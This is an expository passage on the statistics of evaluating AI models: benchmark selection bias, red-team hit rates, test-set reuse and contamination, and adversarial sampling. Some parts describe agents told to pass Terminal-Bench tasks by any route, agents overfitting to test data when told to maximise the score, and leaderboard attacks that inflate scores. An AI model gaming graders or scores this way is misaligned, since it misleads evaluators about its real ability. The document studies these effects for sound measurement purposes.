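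A set can have probability one and still be topologically small. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads approaches one half with probability one, yet the sequences in which this happens form a meagre set. The second player can prevent convergence by alternating between adding a run of heads and a run of tails, each nine times as long as the sequence so far. Each run of heads brings the share of heads to at least 90%, and each run of tails brings it down to 10% or less.

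In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot also explains probability zero using a game. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each toss at the odds for a fair coin. A set of sequences has probability zero for that coin exactly when a single betting scheme makes the gambler's wealth grow without limit on every sequence in the set. For example, a gambler who always stakes everything on heads will have over a million units after 20 heads in a row. Changing the odds to those for a different coin changes which sets have probability zero, whereas the game for meagre sets involves no odds.

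Meagreness measures how easily an opponent can interfere with a sequence, which can differ greatly from how likely the sequence is. Someone tossing a fair coin should still expect the share of heads to approach one half. But suppose a model passes infinitely many tasks and fails infinitely many, and an opponent can insert blocks of tests of any length into its evaluation. The opponent can then keep the overall score swinging forever, even if the evaluator draws all the other tests at random.

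Belot obtains a similar result for random data that may come from any probability measure over sequences. Any method that forecasts the probability of the next item succeeds for only a meagre set of these measures. Randomness alone is therefore not enough to make learning easy, and the guarantees of random sampling also depend on assumptions such as independent draws from an unchanging distribution.

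### Lin's ranking of guarantees

Lin (2024), in *Unified Inductive Logic*, ranks three guarantees that a method can offer when there is enough data. From strongest to weakest, they are getting exactly the true answer, having a high chance of getting exactly the true answer, and having a high chance of getting close to it. Lin recommends aiming for the strongest guarantee that the problem allows, so the standard varies from problem to problem.

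A fair coin could land heads forever, and a coin with two heads certainly will. The data are the same in both cases, so any method for deciding whether the coin is fair will give the same answers and be wrong in at least one case. No method can therefore guarantee the right answer, but a method can have a high chance of giving exactly the right answer. When estimating the coin's bias, the best possible guarantee is a high chance of getting close.

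Requiring the chance of error to approach zero as the sample grows is a slightly weaker standard than almost-sure convergence. Suppose a method's nth answer is wrong with probability 1/n, independently of its other answers. Its chance of error approaches zero, but it will almost surely make infinitely many mistakes, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum.

In some problems, no method can achieve any of the three guarantees. *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (Lin, 2022) describes a "hard raven problem" in which a demon may hide a white raven from the inquirer forever, so the data may never reveal the truth. Lin therefore looks for weaker standards that are achievable but still rule out bad methods.

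The table applies Lin's ranking to a deterministic model and an infinite task family. It assumes that the random draws are independent and that every task has some chance of being drawn.

| Question | How the tests are chosen | Strongest guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model ever fail? | every task, in the order of a list | exactly the true answer |
| Does the model ever fail? | random draws | a high chance of exactly the true answer |
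| Is the success rate exactly 80%? | random draws | a high chance of exactly the true answer |
| What is the success rate? | random draws | a high chance of a close answer |
| Does the model ever fail? | someone permanently withholds tasks | none of the three |

Working through a list of tasks is a more certain way to find out whether the model ever fails than random sampling, because random draws could keep missing the only task it fails. This advantage holds only in the long run, since an evaluator who stops after the first 1,000 tasks on the list has no information about the rest, while 1,000 random draws support a conclusion about the model's average performance.

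### Who supplies the probabilities

When an evaluator selects tasks with a random number generator, the procedure determines the probabilities, and others can check them. Kelly's objection that the measure is a matter of choice is then weak. Countable additivity also matters less, because the error bounds for a fixed number of draws involve only finitely many possible sequences of passes and failures. The evaluator needs countable additivity only for claims about what would happen if testing never stopped.

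Kelly is still right that a very unlucky sequence could occur. In a finite record, however, such a sequence has a small positive probability, which the evaluator can bound and reduce by running more tests. If that probability is one in a billion, a faulty grader or a programming error is far more likely to cause a mistake. Suppes's standard is therefore adequate for this kind of evaluation.

When an opponent chooses the tasks, no procedure determines the probabilities. An evaluator can assume a distribution, but an opponent who learns what it is can choose a stream to which it assigns probability zero. A developer may truthfully say that they drew the published successes at random. But if they chose the distribution after studying the evaluator's method, Angluin's theorem applies, and the method may fail at least half the time.

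Suppes asked for an interesting example in which probability-one results are not good enough, and adversarial testing comes close to providing one. Evaluators sometimes have to worry that someone is arranging their data to defeat their methods, which physicists rarely do. Strictly speaking, the problem is that these cases have no agreed probabilities, so "almost surely" has no agreed meaning. An evaluator can still use an opponent's tests to look for failures. To estimate the average success rate with a known chance of error, the evaluator needs some random draws that the opponent doesn't control.

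## How test selection departs from random sampling in practice

The guarantee of random sampling holds only if the test inputs are drawn at random from a stated family with known probabilities, earlier results don't influence the draws, and nobody has adjusted the model to the inputs drawn. Few real evaluations meet all three conditions. Five common practices violate them in different ways, and they don't all shift the score in the same direction.

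### Benchmarks built from convenient material

Benchmark developers usually start with material that already exists. For example, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the tasks in SWE-bench, a widely used programming test released in 2023, come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a real problem report with the code change that fixed the problem. The model receives the report and the program from before the fix, and it passes if its own change satisfies hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

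The 12 projects are not a random sample of the world's software, so most programming tasks had no chance of selection. A model's success rate on other software could be higher or lower than its score, and the results don't show which. Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for 500 tasks, but that margin doesn't cover this difference. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the margin, but the results still wouldn't represent other software. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about BIG-bench and HELM, two collections that cover hundreds of tasks and metrics but still have fixed test sets.

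Image recognition offers some evidence of how much the choice of test material matters. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard sets of labelled pictures, and tried to match the original collection process. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, largely because the distribution of pictures had shifted. On another variant of the new ImageNet set, the drop was only 3%. Small decisions about which pictures to include therefore changed the score by more than many of the differences developers advertise.

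The ranking of the models barely changed, however. A convenience benchmark measures success on its own tasks, and it may also show which of two models is better at similar ones. It estimates much less reliably how often either model succeeds on tasks outside the benchmark.

### Keeping the tasks that a model fails

Once models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, the scores no longer separate them, and developers look for harder tasks. One way to find them is to run an existing model on candidate tasks and keep the ones it fails.

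Suppose models A and B each solve 800 of the 1,000 arithmetic tasks, and their failures are independent. A developer keeps only the 200 tasks that A fails. A then scores 0%, while B solves about 160 of them, or 80%. The whole gap comes from the filter, since the models are equally good on the full family. If the developer had kept only the tasks that B fails, the scores would have been reversed.

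B's score on the filtered set is the share of A's failures that B can solve, so it depends on how much their failures overlap. If the two models fail exactly the same tasks, B also scores 0%, and if they have no failures in common, B scores 100%. Models trained similarly to A may well share many of its failures, so the filter tends to lower their scores too.

A model can also fail tasks by chance. If model A has an 80% chance of passing each of 1,000 tasks, it will fail about 200 in a single run, but it will pass about 160 of those 200 on a second run. A developer who keeps the tasks A failed the first time has therefore kept tasks that are no harder for A than the rest.

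Dynabench, introduced in 2021, made this kind of selection continuous. Wu and colleagues describe it as an effort to generate new test cases that reveal hidden failures. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* explains that in such dynamic benchmarks, developers alternate between training models and collecting examples the models get wrong, so the test gets harder as the models improve. Researchers at the institute later proved that progress can stall after a few rounds.

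Terminal-Bench 3 is a recent benchmark for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Contributors propose tasks and reviewers decide which to accept. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify why 555 proposals were closed without acceptance. The most common reason was that the task was too easy, and agents had passed the tasks in that group 64% of the time on average. Agents' results therefore influenced which tasks were accepted, so a low score on the benchmark partly reflects this selection. The benchmark is still useful for tracking whether new agents can do what earlier ones could not, but it doesn't estimate how often agents succeed at the work people would ordinarily give them. To correct for the selection, an evaluator would need to know each task's chance of being accepted.

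Filtering on failures also concentrates faulty tasks. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 arithmetic tasks have a broken grader that rejects every answer. They make up 2% of the family but 10% of the 200 tasks that A fails. If the developer then keeps only the tasks that B also fails, about 53 remain, and 38% are faulty. After filtering on the failures of a third model of the same quality, about 26 remain, and 77% are faulty.

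OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, which caused many correct solutions to fail. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with. The auditors found about 82 flawed problems, which is 16% of the 500.

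### What it means when no agent solves a task

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues carried out a more systematic audit of Terminal-Bench. Its records covered 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials, and on 125 of the tasks no agent had ever passed an ordinary trial. Every task should come with a grader and a reference solution by its author. The auditors sorted the 125 tasks by going through these rules in order and applying the first that fitted:

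1. If the reference solution fails, the task is broken.
2. If at least half of the agents' failures came from the test infrastructure, the result says little about the agents.
3. If there is firm evidence that an agent can pass only by getting round the grader, the task needs a redesign.
4. If the records include at least one run of the reference solution, and it passed every time, the task is a "certified-unsolved candidate".
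5. In all other cases, nobody has shown that the task is solvable.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Mostly infrastructure failures | 8 |
| Passable only by getting round the grader | 4 |
| Certified-unsolved candidate | 78 |
| Solvability not established | 21 |

Two of the tasks show a pass rate of 0% on a leaderboard, but for different reasons. Agents failed all 33 trials of iron-codex, and the median failed attempt used about 275,000 output tokens. The reference solution passes, so the agents' failures are informative. All 18 attempts at pipeline-tied-weights ended in infrastructure failures before the agents had done any substantial work.

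The certified label means less than it might seem to. For 53 of the 78 tasks, it relies on a single run of the reference solution, which shows only that the grader accepts that solution. The grader may still reject other correct ones. The agents may also have failed for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, such as trouble installing software. A longer budget or a different prompt might also have changed the result, as with GPT-5.6 Sol's failures.

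### Searching for failures

A red team uses each result to decide what to try next, which breaks the rule that earlier results must not influence later draws. Suppose the 1,000 arithmetic tasks fall into ten groups of 100, and the model fails every task in the fourth and ninth groups and passes all the others. A tester tries one task from each group in order until one fails, then tests the rest of that group. The tester records three passes and then 100 failures, a failure rate of 97%, although the model fails only 20% of the 1,000 tasks.

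A tester who stops at the first failure will get a misleading hit rate, even when drawing tasks at random. If the model fails the first task, the hit rate is 100%. If it first fails on the second task, the hit rate is 50%, and on the third, 33%. For a true failure rate q, the average hit rate over many searches is q ln(1/q)/(1 − q). When q is 20%, the average is 40%, twice the true rate.

Hit rates are usually higher than the failure rate in ordinary use, but they can be lower. For example, a red team may concentrate on dangerous requests that the developer has trained the model to refuse, while ordinary users run into other kinds of mistakes. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how likely the search was to reach each task.

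A red team's search can still find failures that random sampling would probably miss. The effort needed also indicates how hard it would be for real attackers to find them, if those attackers have similar skills and resources. For estimating that difficulty, the red team's hit rate may be more relevant than the failure rate among everyday requests.

OpenAI used an adaptive search to test whether models had memorised SWE-bench Verified. For each problem, it gave GPT-5 the description, the correct fix and the hidden tests, and let it question three other models for up to 15 turns, changing its approach after each answer. Because GPT-5 had the solution, another model checked that it hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. This shows that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but not what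 share of the 500 each had memorised.

In 4,668 Terminal-Bench trials, agents were told to pass by any available route, which helps to expose weak graders. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues counted these trials separately from the 21,219 ordinary ones, so a pass obtained by cheating didn't count as evidence that an agent could do the task.

### Using one test set many times

Reusing test items can make a score misleading even if the evaluator drew them at random and kept the answers secret. If a developer sees a score, changes the model and submits it again, the new model is no longer independent of the items drawn.

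In a competition with 1,000 yes-or-no items whose answers are hidden, a participant who knows nothing about the items can submit 500 sets of random guesses. Each set typically scores a little over one point above or below 50%. If a set scores below 50%, the participant flips all its answers, which turns 49% into 51%. The 500 sets now score about 51.3% on average. The participant then answers each item by a majority vote of the sets. The small advantages add up, and the combined answers score about 71%, even though the participant would score only 50% on new items.

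For k submissions and n items, the expected score is roughly Φ(√(2k/πn)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. With 500 submissions and 1,000 items, the square root is 0.564 and the expected score is 71%. With 2,000 submissions, the score would be 87%. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a version in which the participant discards the sets that score below half instead of flipping them, which would yield about 65.5% with 500 submissions.

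If the participant had fixed all 500 sets before seeing any scores, Hoeffding's bound would guarantee with 95% confidence that every score was within about 7 points of the truth. The final submission is 21 points off because the participant built it from the earlier scores. The largest error grows only with the square root of log k when k submissions are fixed in advance, but under this attack it grows with the square root of k until the score approaches 100%.

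Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what participants learn from the leaderboard. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 2 points. If a new submission beats the best published score by more than the step, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise, the participant sees only the previous best score. In the example above, the published score would typically rise only about twice in 500 random submissions, so the participant would learn almost nothing about which sets to combine.

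The proof works by counting the possible submissions. Scores can't exceed 100%, so with a fixed step the published score can rise only a limited number of times, and there are relatively few possible sequences of feedback. A participant with a deterministic strategy can therefore produce only a limited number of different submissions. Hoeffding's bound can cover all of them at once, as if they had been fixed in advance. The Ladder guarantees an accurate score only for the best submission so far.

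In Blum and Hardt's experiments with 4,000 hidden answers, their attack strongly inflated the scores on an ordinary leaderboard but had little effect on the Ladder. They also re-ran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle machine learning competition, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

The guarantee requires very large test sets, though. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that keeping the error to 1 point takes about a million items. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) proves a better error rate for a randomised version of the Ladder, which would reduce the million items to about 100,000, ignoring constants. The 2015 paper also shows that someone with unlimited accounts can defeat a Ladder that keeps a separate record for each account, because every new account's first submission receives a score.

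*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a reusable holdout, which analysts can use to answer many more kinds of question. An analyst has full access to a training set but can consult the test set, or holdout, only through a program called Thresholdout. When the analyst asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy, Thresholdout calculates it on both sets and compares the two values, with some random noise in the comparison. If the values are close, it returns the one from the training set, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. Otherwise, it returns the holdout value with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers.

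Because the noise provides differential privacy, the analyst can ask a number of questions exponential in the size of the holdout, provided they don't overfit too often. In one experiment, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 test items with 10,000 attributes each and labelled them at random. An analyst who chose the 500 most promising attributes, checking them against an ordinary holdout, seemed to get more than 63% of the labels right. The true figure was 50%, and Thresholdout prevented this overestimate.

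### How much overfitting occurs

Researchers have reused popular test sets for years without limiting feedback in these ways, and the reuse seems to have done little damage. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* found that an extra point of accuracy on the original ImageNet test set came with more than a point on a new one, and CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. If researchers had merely adapted their models to the old test sets, later gains on them should have brought smaller and smaller gains on the new ones.

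In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Participants in these competitions see their scores on a public part of the test set, but scores on a hidden part determine the winner. Among the best submissions, overfitting typically accounted for less than 1% of accuracy. The exceptions often had very small test sets, such as one with 90 public items.

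More recently, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of choosing training settings by their scores on the test set. This raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and the test. Only 2 of 40 models changed rank when all of them had this advantage, but 18 overtook a rival when each had it alone. The researchers tried 30 random settings per run and didn't use earlier scores to choose later settings, so their results provide little evidence about more determined attempts.

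One explanation is that successful research takes few bits of information from the test set. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents develop machine learning models on eight datasets. Some agents saw full scores, while others learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. The agents with less feedback did at least as well. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible patterns of this limited feedback. With 5,000 test items, Hoeffding's bound limits the error to 4.7 points across all of them.

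The same agents could overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the test data used for feedback and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 points where an agent had set a new record, its result on the test data was more than 10% better than its result on data it hadn't seen.

Leaderboards that publish several scores per model are also easier to exploit. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) test an attack that submits thousands of random combinations of two language models and uses the feedback to build a final one. On average across four benchmarks, the attack won an undeserved first place in 95% of trials when the leaderboard revealed per-task results for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, and in 49% when it revealed only new overall records. Many different submissions can be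 the best at some task, so the Ladder's limit on the number of published improvements no longer offers much protection. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes such errors.

Developers can also inflate a score without learning anything from the feedback by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. If ten versions each have a true success rate of 80% and their results on 1,000 tasks vary independently, the highest score will average about 82%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, let a small group of companies test versions privately and submit only the one they preferred. In its simulations, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points on the Arena's scale.

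Reuse and selective reporting both push scores upwards. The ranking usually remains informative if developers had similar access to the test and used it similarly. A company that had many private attempts may rank above a competitor that had one, even if their models are equally good.

### Training on the test items

A developer who trains a model on the test items breaks the guarantee more directly. This is called contamination, and it often happens by accident because developers collect training text from the internet, where many benchmarks and their solutions are available. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a task family but has memorised the answers to 300 of the 1,000 test tasks. If it solves 60% of the other 700, it will score 72%. The evaluator sees only the 72% and can't tell how much of it comes from memory.

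In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI concluded that such gains no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real programming ability and increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark the models had seen in training.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, could be solved only by adding a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. This memorized detail helped the model pass a flawed test that a capable programmer without that knowledge would probably have failed. Because bad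 tests lower scores and contamination raises them, nobody can say whether a score of 80.9% overstates or understates ability on these problems.

Contamination can also come from the earliest stage of training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined base models, which haven't yet been trained further to make them useful as assistants. Across 20 benchmarks, some base models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in their input. Giving no credit for these items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking.

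In the example with 300 memorised tasks, this correction would reduce the score from 72% to 42%, although the model might have solved many of the 300 without having seen them. Leaving those tasks out would give the correct 60%, but only if they are as difficult as the rest. The evaluator would also have to find all of them, and a model may benefit from having seen a task even if it cannot recite it.

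OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where its search found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. It also argues for benchmarks with privately written tasks, which can keep the answers out of the training data. But the people writing those tasks still choose what to include. Unless someone draws the tasks at random from a stated family, the score has the same limitation as one based on 12 Python projects.

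## What can be inferred from adaptive or adversarial tests

An evaluator can learn a good deal from a red team's score, even though it doesn't estimate the model's average success rate over the whole task family. How much they learn depends on which claim they want to test and what they know about how the testers chose the tasks.

### Chance in the tasks and chance in the answers

An evaluation's results can vary by chance because the tasks are drawn at random and because the model may answer the same task differently each time. An adversary who picks the tasks removes the randomness in the tasks but not in the answers, unless they can predict the model's random choices.

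Suppose a model passes any short sum with probability 90% and any long sum with probability 40%. An opponent runs 1,000 trials and looks at all earlier results before choosing each sum. If they choose 300 short sums and 700 long ones, the average success probability across these sums is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40%, or 55%. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the observed score is within 4.3 points of this average, whatever strategy the opponent follows.

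For n trials, the probability that the score differs by ε or more from the average success probability on the tasks shown is at most 2e^(−2nε²). This is the same bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for independent draws, so 4,612 trials again give a margin of 2 points.

The proof uses a running total of surprises, which rises by 1 − p(t) after a pass on task t and falls by p(t) after a failure. The expected change is zero whichever task the opponent picks, so the total is a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its current value. The proof has four more steps.

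1. Hoeffding showed that for any number λ, the expected value of e^(λ × change) is at most e^(λ²/8), whatever the success probability of the task.
2. Since this holds after every possible history, the factors for n trials can be multiplied together. The expected value of e^(λ × total) is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8).
3. A total of nε or more makes e^(λ × total) at least e^(λnε). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε), which equals e^(−2nε²) when λ is 4ε.
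4. The same argument covers a total of −nε or less, which doubles the bound.

The score is therefore as accurate as it would be with random draws, but it estimates a different quantity, the average of p(t) over the tasks the opponent chose. If the model is deterministic, each p(t) is 0 or 1, and the score equals that average.

The guarantee requires fresh randomness in every trial. If a provider stores the model's answers and reuses them for repeated prompts, a thousand repetitions of a prompt count as only one trial. An opponent who can stop the test at any time might also wait for a lucky streak, so the evaluator must either fix the number of trials in advance or use the same wider margin tₙ that let an evaluator check the result after every random draw.

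The score also bounds the model's lowest and highest success probabilities in the family. The lowest can't be higher than the average over the tasks tested. If a model passes 30% of a red team's 1,000 trials, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its lowest success probability is at most 34.3%. By the same reasoning, its highest is at least 25.7%.

### Weighting results by their chance of selection

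To estimate the family average from an uneven selection of tasks, the evaluator needs to know how likely each task was to be selected. Suppose the family of 1,000 arithmetic tasks consists of 500 short sums, of which the model solves 480, and 500 long sums, of which it solves 320. The evaluator finds long sums more interesting, so he draws 80 long sums and 20 short ones, at random from each group. The model passes 51 of the long sums and 19 of the short ones, for a raw score of 70%, but its true rate is 80%.

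Each short sum had a 4% chance of selection and each long sum a 16% chance. The evaluator divides each result by its chance of selection, so a short sum stands for 25 tasks and a long sum for 6.25. The estimated number of solved tasks is 19 × 25 + 51 × 6.25, or about 794 out of 1,000. This method, called the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, is unbiased, which means that its average over all possible draws equals the true rate.

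If the evaluator draws only long sums, weighting cannot correct the estimate, because short sums have zero probability of selection and their weights would require dividing by zero. Even if the evaluator tests all 500 long sums and the model solves 320, its success rate on the whole family could be anywhere from 32% to 82%, depending on how many short sums it can solve.

Drawing tests unevenly from the groups can give a more precise estimate than drawing them evenly. The model solves nearly all the short sums, so their results vary less and the evaluator needs fewer of them. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that the best number of draws from each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. For 100 draws, that is about 29 short sums and 71 long ones. The table ignores the small correction for drawing without replacement.

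| How the evaluator draws 100 tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|
| From the whole family at random | 4.0 points |
| 50 short, 50 long | 3.7 points |
| 20 short, 80 long | 3.5 points |
| 29 short, 71 long | 3.4 points |

The evaluator may change the selection probabilities after every result, provided they record them. The expected value of each weighted result, given the past results, is still the family average, so the errors again form a martingale. If every task always keeps at least half the chance it would have in an even draw, no result gets more than double weight. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality then gives the usual guarantee with at most four times as many draws. The evaluator can therefore estimate the family average from tasks they selected adaptively, but not from tasks an opponent selected with unknown probabilities.

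### Adaptive methods that need fewer tests

Neyman's rule requires the standard deviation in each group, which the evaluator doesn't know before testing. Active testing tries to solve this by using a second model, which takes less compute to run, to predict where the results will vary. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this second model can be smaller than the one under test and doesn't need updating as results come in.

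*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models that write out full answers. A smaller model answers every question in the pool ten times. The method sorts the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of those answers varies, and uses the smaller model's consistency in each group to estimate how many questions to draw from that group. The evaluator then draws questions at random within each group, grades the larger model's answers and weights the results.

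A poor guess by the smaller model makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every group gets at least one draw. On four benchmarks, the method needed on average 22.9% fewer graded answers than sampling evenly to reach the same precision.

Liu and colleagues also tried giving every question its own selection probability, but this did no better than even sampling. The problem was questions that were easy for the smaller model but not for the larger one. In a pool of 1,000 questions, a question with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 questions if selected, so one unexpected failure moves the estimate by 10 percentage points. Grouping the questions avoids such extreme weights.

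Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cer-Eval*, present a method that learns from the tested model's own results. After a first batch of tests, it repeats these steps:

1. It divides the test points into groups in which the model's results seem to be similar.
2. It calculates an average and a margin of error for each group.
3. It stops if the combined margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, it runs another test from the group where one more result would reduce the combined margin most.

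The evaluator can look at the margin after every test without losing the 95% guarantee. Wang and colleagues proved that, without further knowledge of the model, looking repeatedly adds very little to the number of tests required. That number is on the order of (ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε))/ε², where δ is the allowed chance of error and ε is the margin, and no method can do better in general. The term for repeated looks, ln ln(1/ε), is only about 1.5 for a margin of 1 point.

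Cer-Eval reportedly uses 20% to 40% fewer test points on real benchmarks, but the reduction depends heavily on the margin of error. For OpenAI's GPT-4o on MMLU and MATH, two sets of academic questions, it was 30–40% when the evaluator accepted a margin 1.5 times as wide as the full test set would give, but 5–10% at the original margin. On AlpacaEval, which compares models' written answers, it was 10% at the wider margin.

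An evaluator who chose the wider margin in advance could do better than this with plain random sampling. By Hoeffding's bound, a margin 1.5 times as wide needs about 56% fewer tests (1 − 1/1.5²). Cer-Eval is more useful to evaluators who don't know in advance what margin they will need, or who want the original margin with slightly fewer tests. Its guarantee assumes the test points are independent draws from the distribution of interest, so it can't make a convenience benchmark representative.

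### An opponent who adds to the pool

So far the evaluator has drawn tasks from a fixed pool, but sometimes the pool grows during the evaluation. For example, a company might grade a random sample of the requests that users send to its model. A user who learns which requests the company grades could use that information to choose later requests.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, study sampling as a game between a sampler and an opponent. In each round, the opponent submits an item, the sampler decides at random whether to keep it, and the opponent sees the decision. The goal of the sampler is for the share of items with a given property to be about the same in the sample as among all the items submitted.

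A simple attack can make the sample unrepresentative. Suppose each request contains a number between 0 and 1, and the company keeps one request in ten at random. The opponent starts with 0.5, then submits a larger number if the company kept the last request and a smaller one if it didn't, each time choosing the midpoint of the remaining range. For example, if the company discards 0.5, keeps 0.25 and discards 0.375, the next number is 0.3125. Every kept number is then smaller than every discarded one. After 1,000 requests, the sample consists of the hundred or so smallest numbers in the stream.

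A model that fails exactly on those numbers would score 0% on the sample and about 90% on the full stream. But the opponent can't use this attack against a model that was fixed beforehand, because the boundary between kept and discarded numbers depends on the company's later random choices.

For one fixed, deterministic model, random sampling therefore still works. Each request the model fails adds 1 to the number of failures in the stream. The company keeps that request with probability 1/10, and if kept, it adds 10 to the estimate. The estimate also rises by 1 on average, so the difference between the two numbers is a martingale whatever the opponent submits. The ordinary Azuma-Hoeffding inequality gives a weak bound on this difference because the estimate moves in large but infrequent jumps. In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, Woodruff and Zhou (2026)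 present the proof with a sharper inequality that accounts for how rare the jumps are.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's bound applies to reservoir sampling, which keeps a fixed number of items. Once the reservoir is full, a new item sometimes replaces a randomly chosen old one. A reservoir of 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² items is enough for one model. For a margin of 2 points and 95% confidence, that is about 18,400 items, four times as many as Hoeffding's bound requires for a fixed pool.

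If the company uses the same sample to evaluate many models, the guarantee must hold for all their sets of failures at once. For M models fixed in advance, the sample needs 2(ln M + ln(2/δ))/ε² items, or about 53,000 for 1,000 models. This formula gives no finite sample size when the collection of possible failure sets is infinite.

When the pool of tasks is fixed, whether a sample is large enough for an infinite collection of models depends on the collection's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of tasks on which models in the collection can produce every combination of passes and failures. Suppose each model solves all sums up to some number of digits and fails all longer ones. The VC dimension is then 1, because no model can fail a short sum and solve a longer one. A sample of moderate size is enough for all these models, even if there are infinitely many.

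An opponent who builds the pool of tasks can exploit a different measure, the Littlestone dimension, in which the next task may depend on the previous answer. The table shows a small decision tree that starts with a two-digit sum, for models whose limit is 0, 1, 2 or 3 digits.

| Two-digit sum | Next task | Result | Limit that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| solved | three-digit sum | solved | 3 digits |
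| solved | three-digit sum | failed | 2 digits |
| failed | one-digit sum | solved | 1 digit |
| failed | one-digit sum | failed | 0 digits |

Each of the four paths through the tree fits one of the possible models. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree with this property, which is 2 here. If the possible limits run from 0 to 7 digits, the dimension is 3, and if they have no maximum, it is infinite.

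The opponent can use such a tree to choose which tasks to submit. They submit the first task, follow the "solved" branch if the sampler keeps it and the "failed" branch otherwise, and repeat this for each task they reach. At the end of the path, some model in the collection solves every submitted task the sampler kept and fails the rest. A deeper tree lets the opponent continue for longer.

Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, proved that a sample of fixed size can represent streams of any length for every set in the collection at once, with high probability, if and only if the Littlestone dimension d is finite. A sample size on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is then enough. *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* (2023) notes that this is the formula for a fixed pool with the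 Littlestone dimension in place of the VC dimension. Simple random sampling works at this size, so the company needs a larger sample but no special defence.

The attack also requires a huge supply of different items. In Woodruff and Zhou's version for a finite set, an opponent who submits 1,000 items must have more than 10¹²⁴ to choose from. Written prompts could provide that many, since there are more than 10¹²⁴ strings of 88 letters. It is much less likely, however, that any real model's failures would match the boundary the opponent happens to create. The danger is greater if a developer trains a model after seeing the sample, because the model is then not fixed in advance.

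### Testing claims by betting

Many capability claims imply a forecast for each task. An evaluator can test such a claim by betting against the forecasts with imaginary money. *Logic of subjective probability* (Vovk, 2023) describes this approach, which Vovk developed with Glenn Shafer. A bettor starts with one unit of capital, may never go into debt, and makes only bets that would be fair if the forecasts were correct. If the bettor becomes rich, the forecasts are probably wrong.

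Suppose a developer claims that a model passes every task in a family with probability at least 80%, and a red team chooses the tasks. A bettor against this claim multiplies their capital by 1.5 after each failure and by 0.875 after each pass. If the true probability of a pass is 80%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1. If the true probability is higher, the bettor loses money on average. With 70 passes in 100 trials, the capital grows to about 17 times its starting value. If the next 100 trials go the same way, it grows to about 280 times its starting value.

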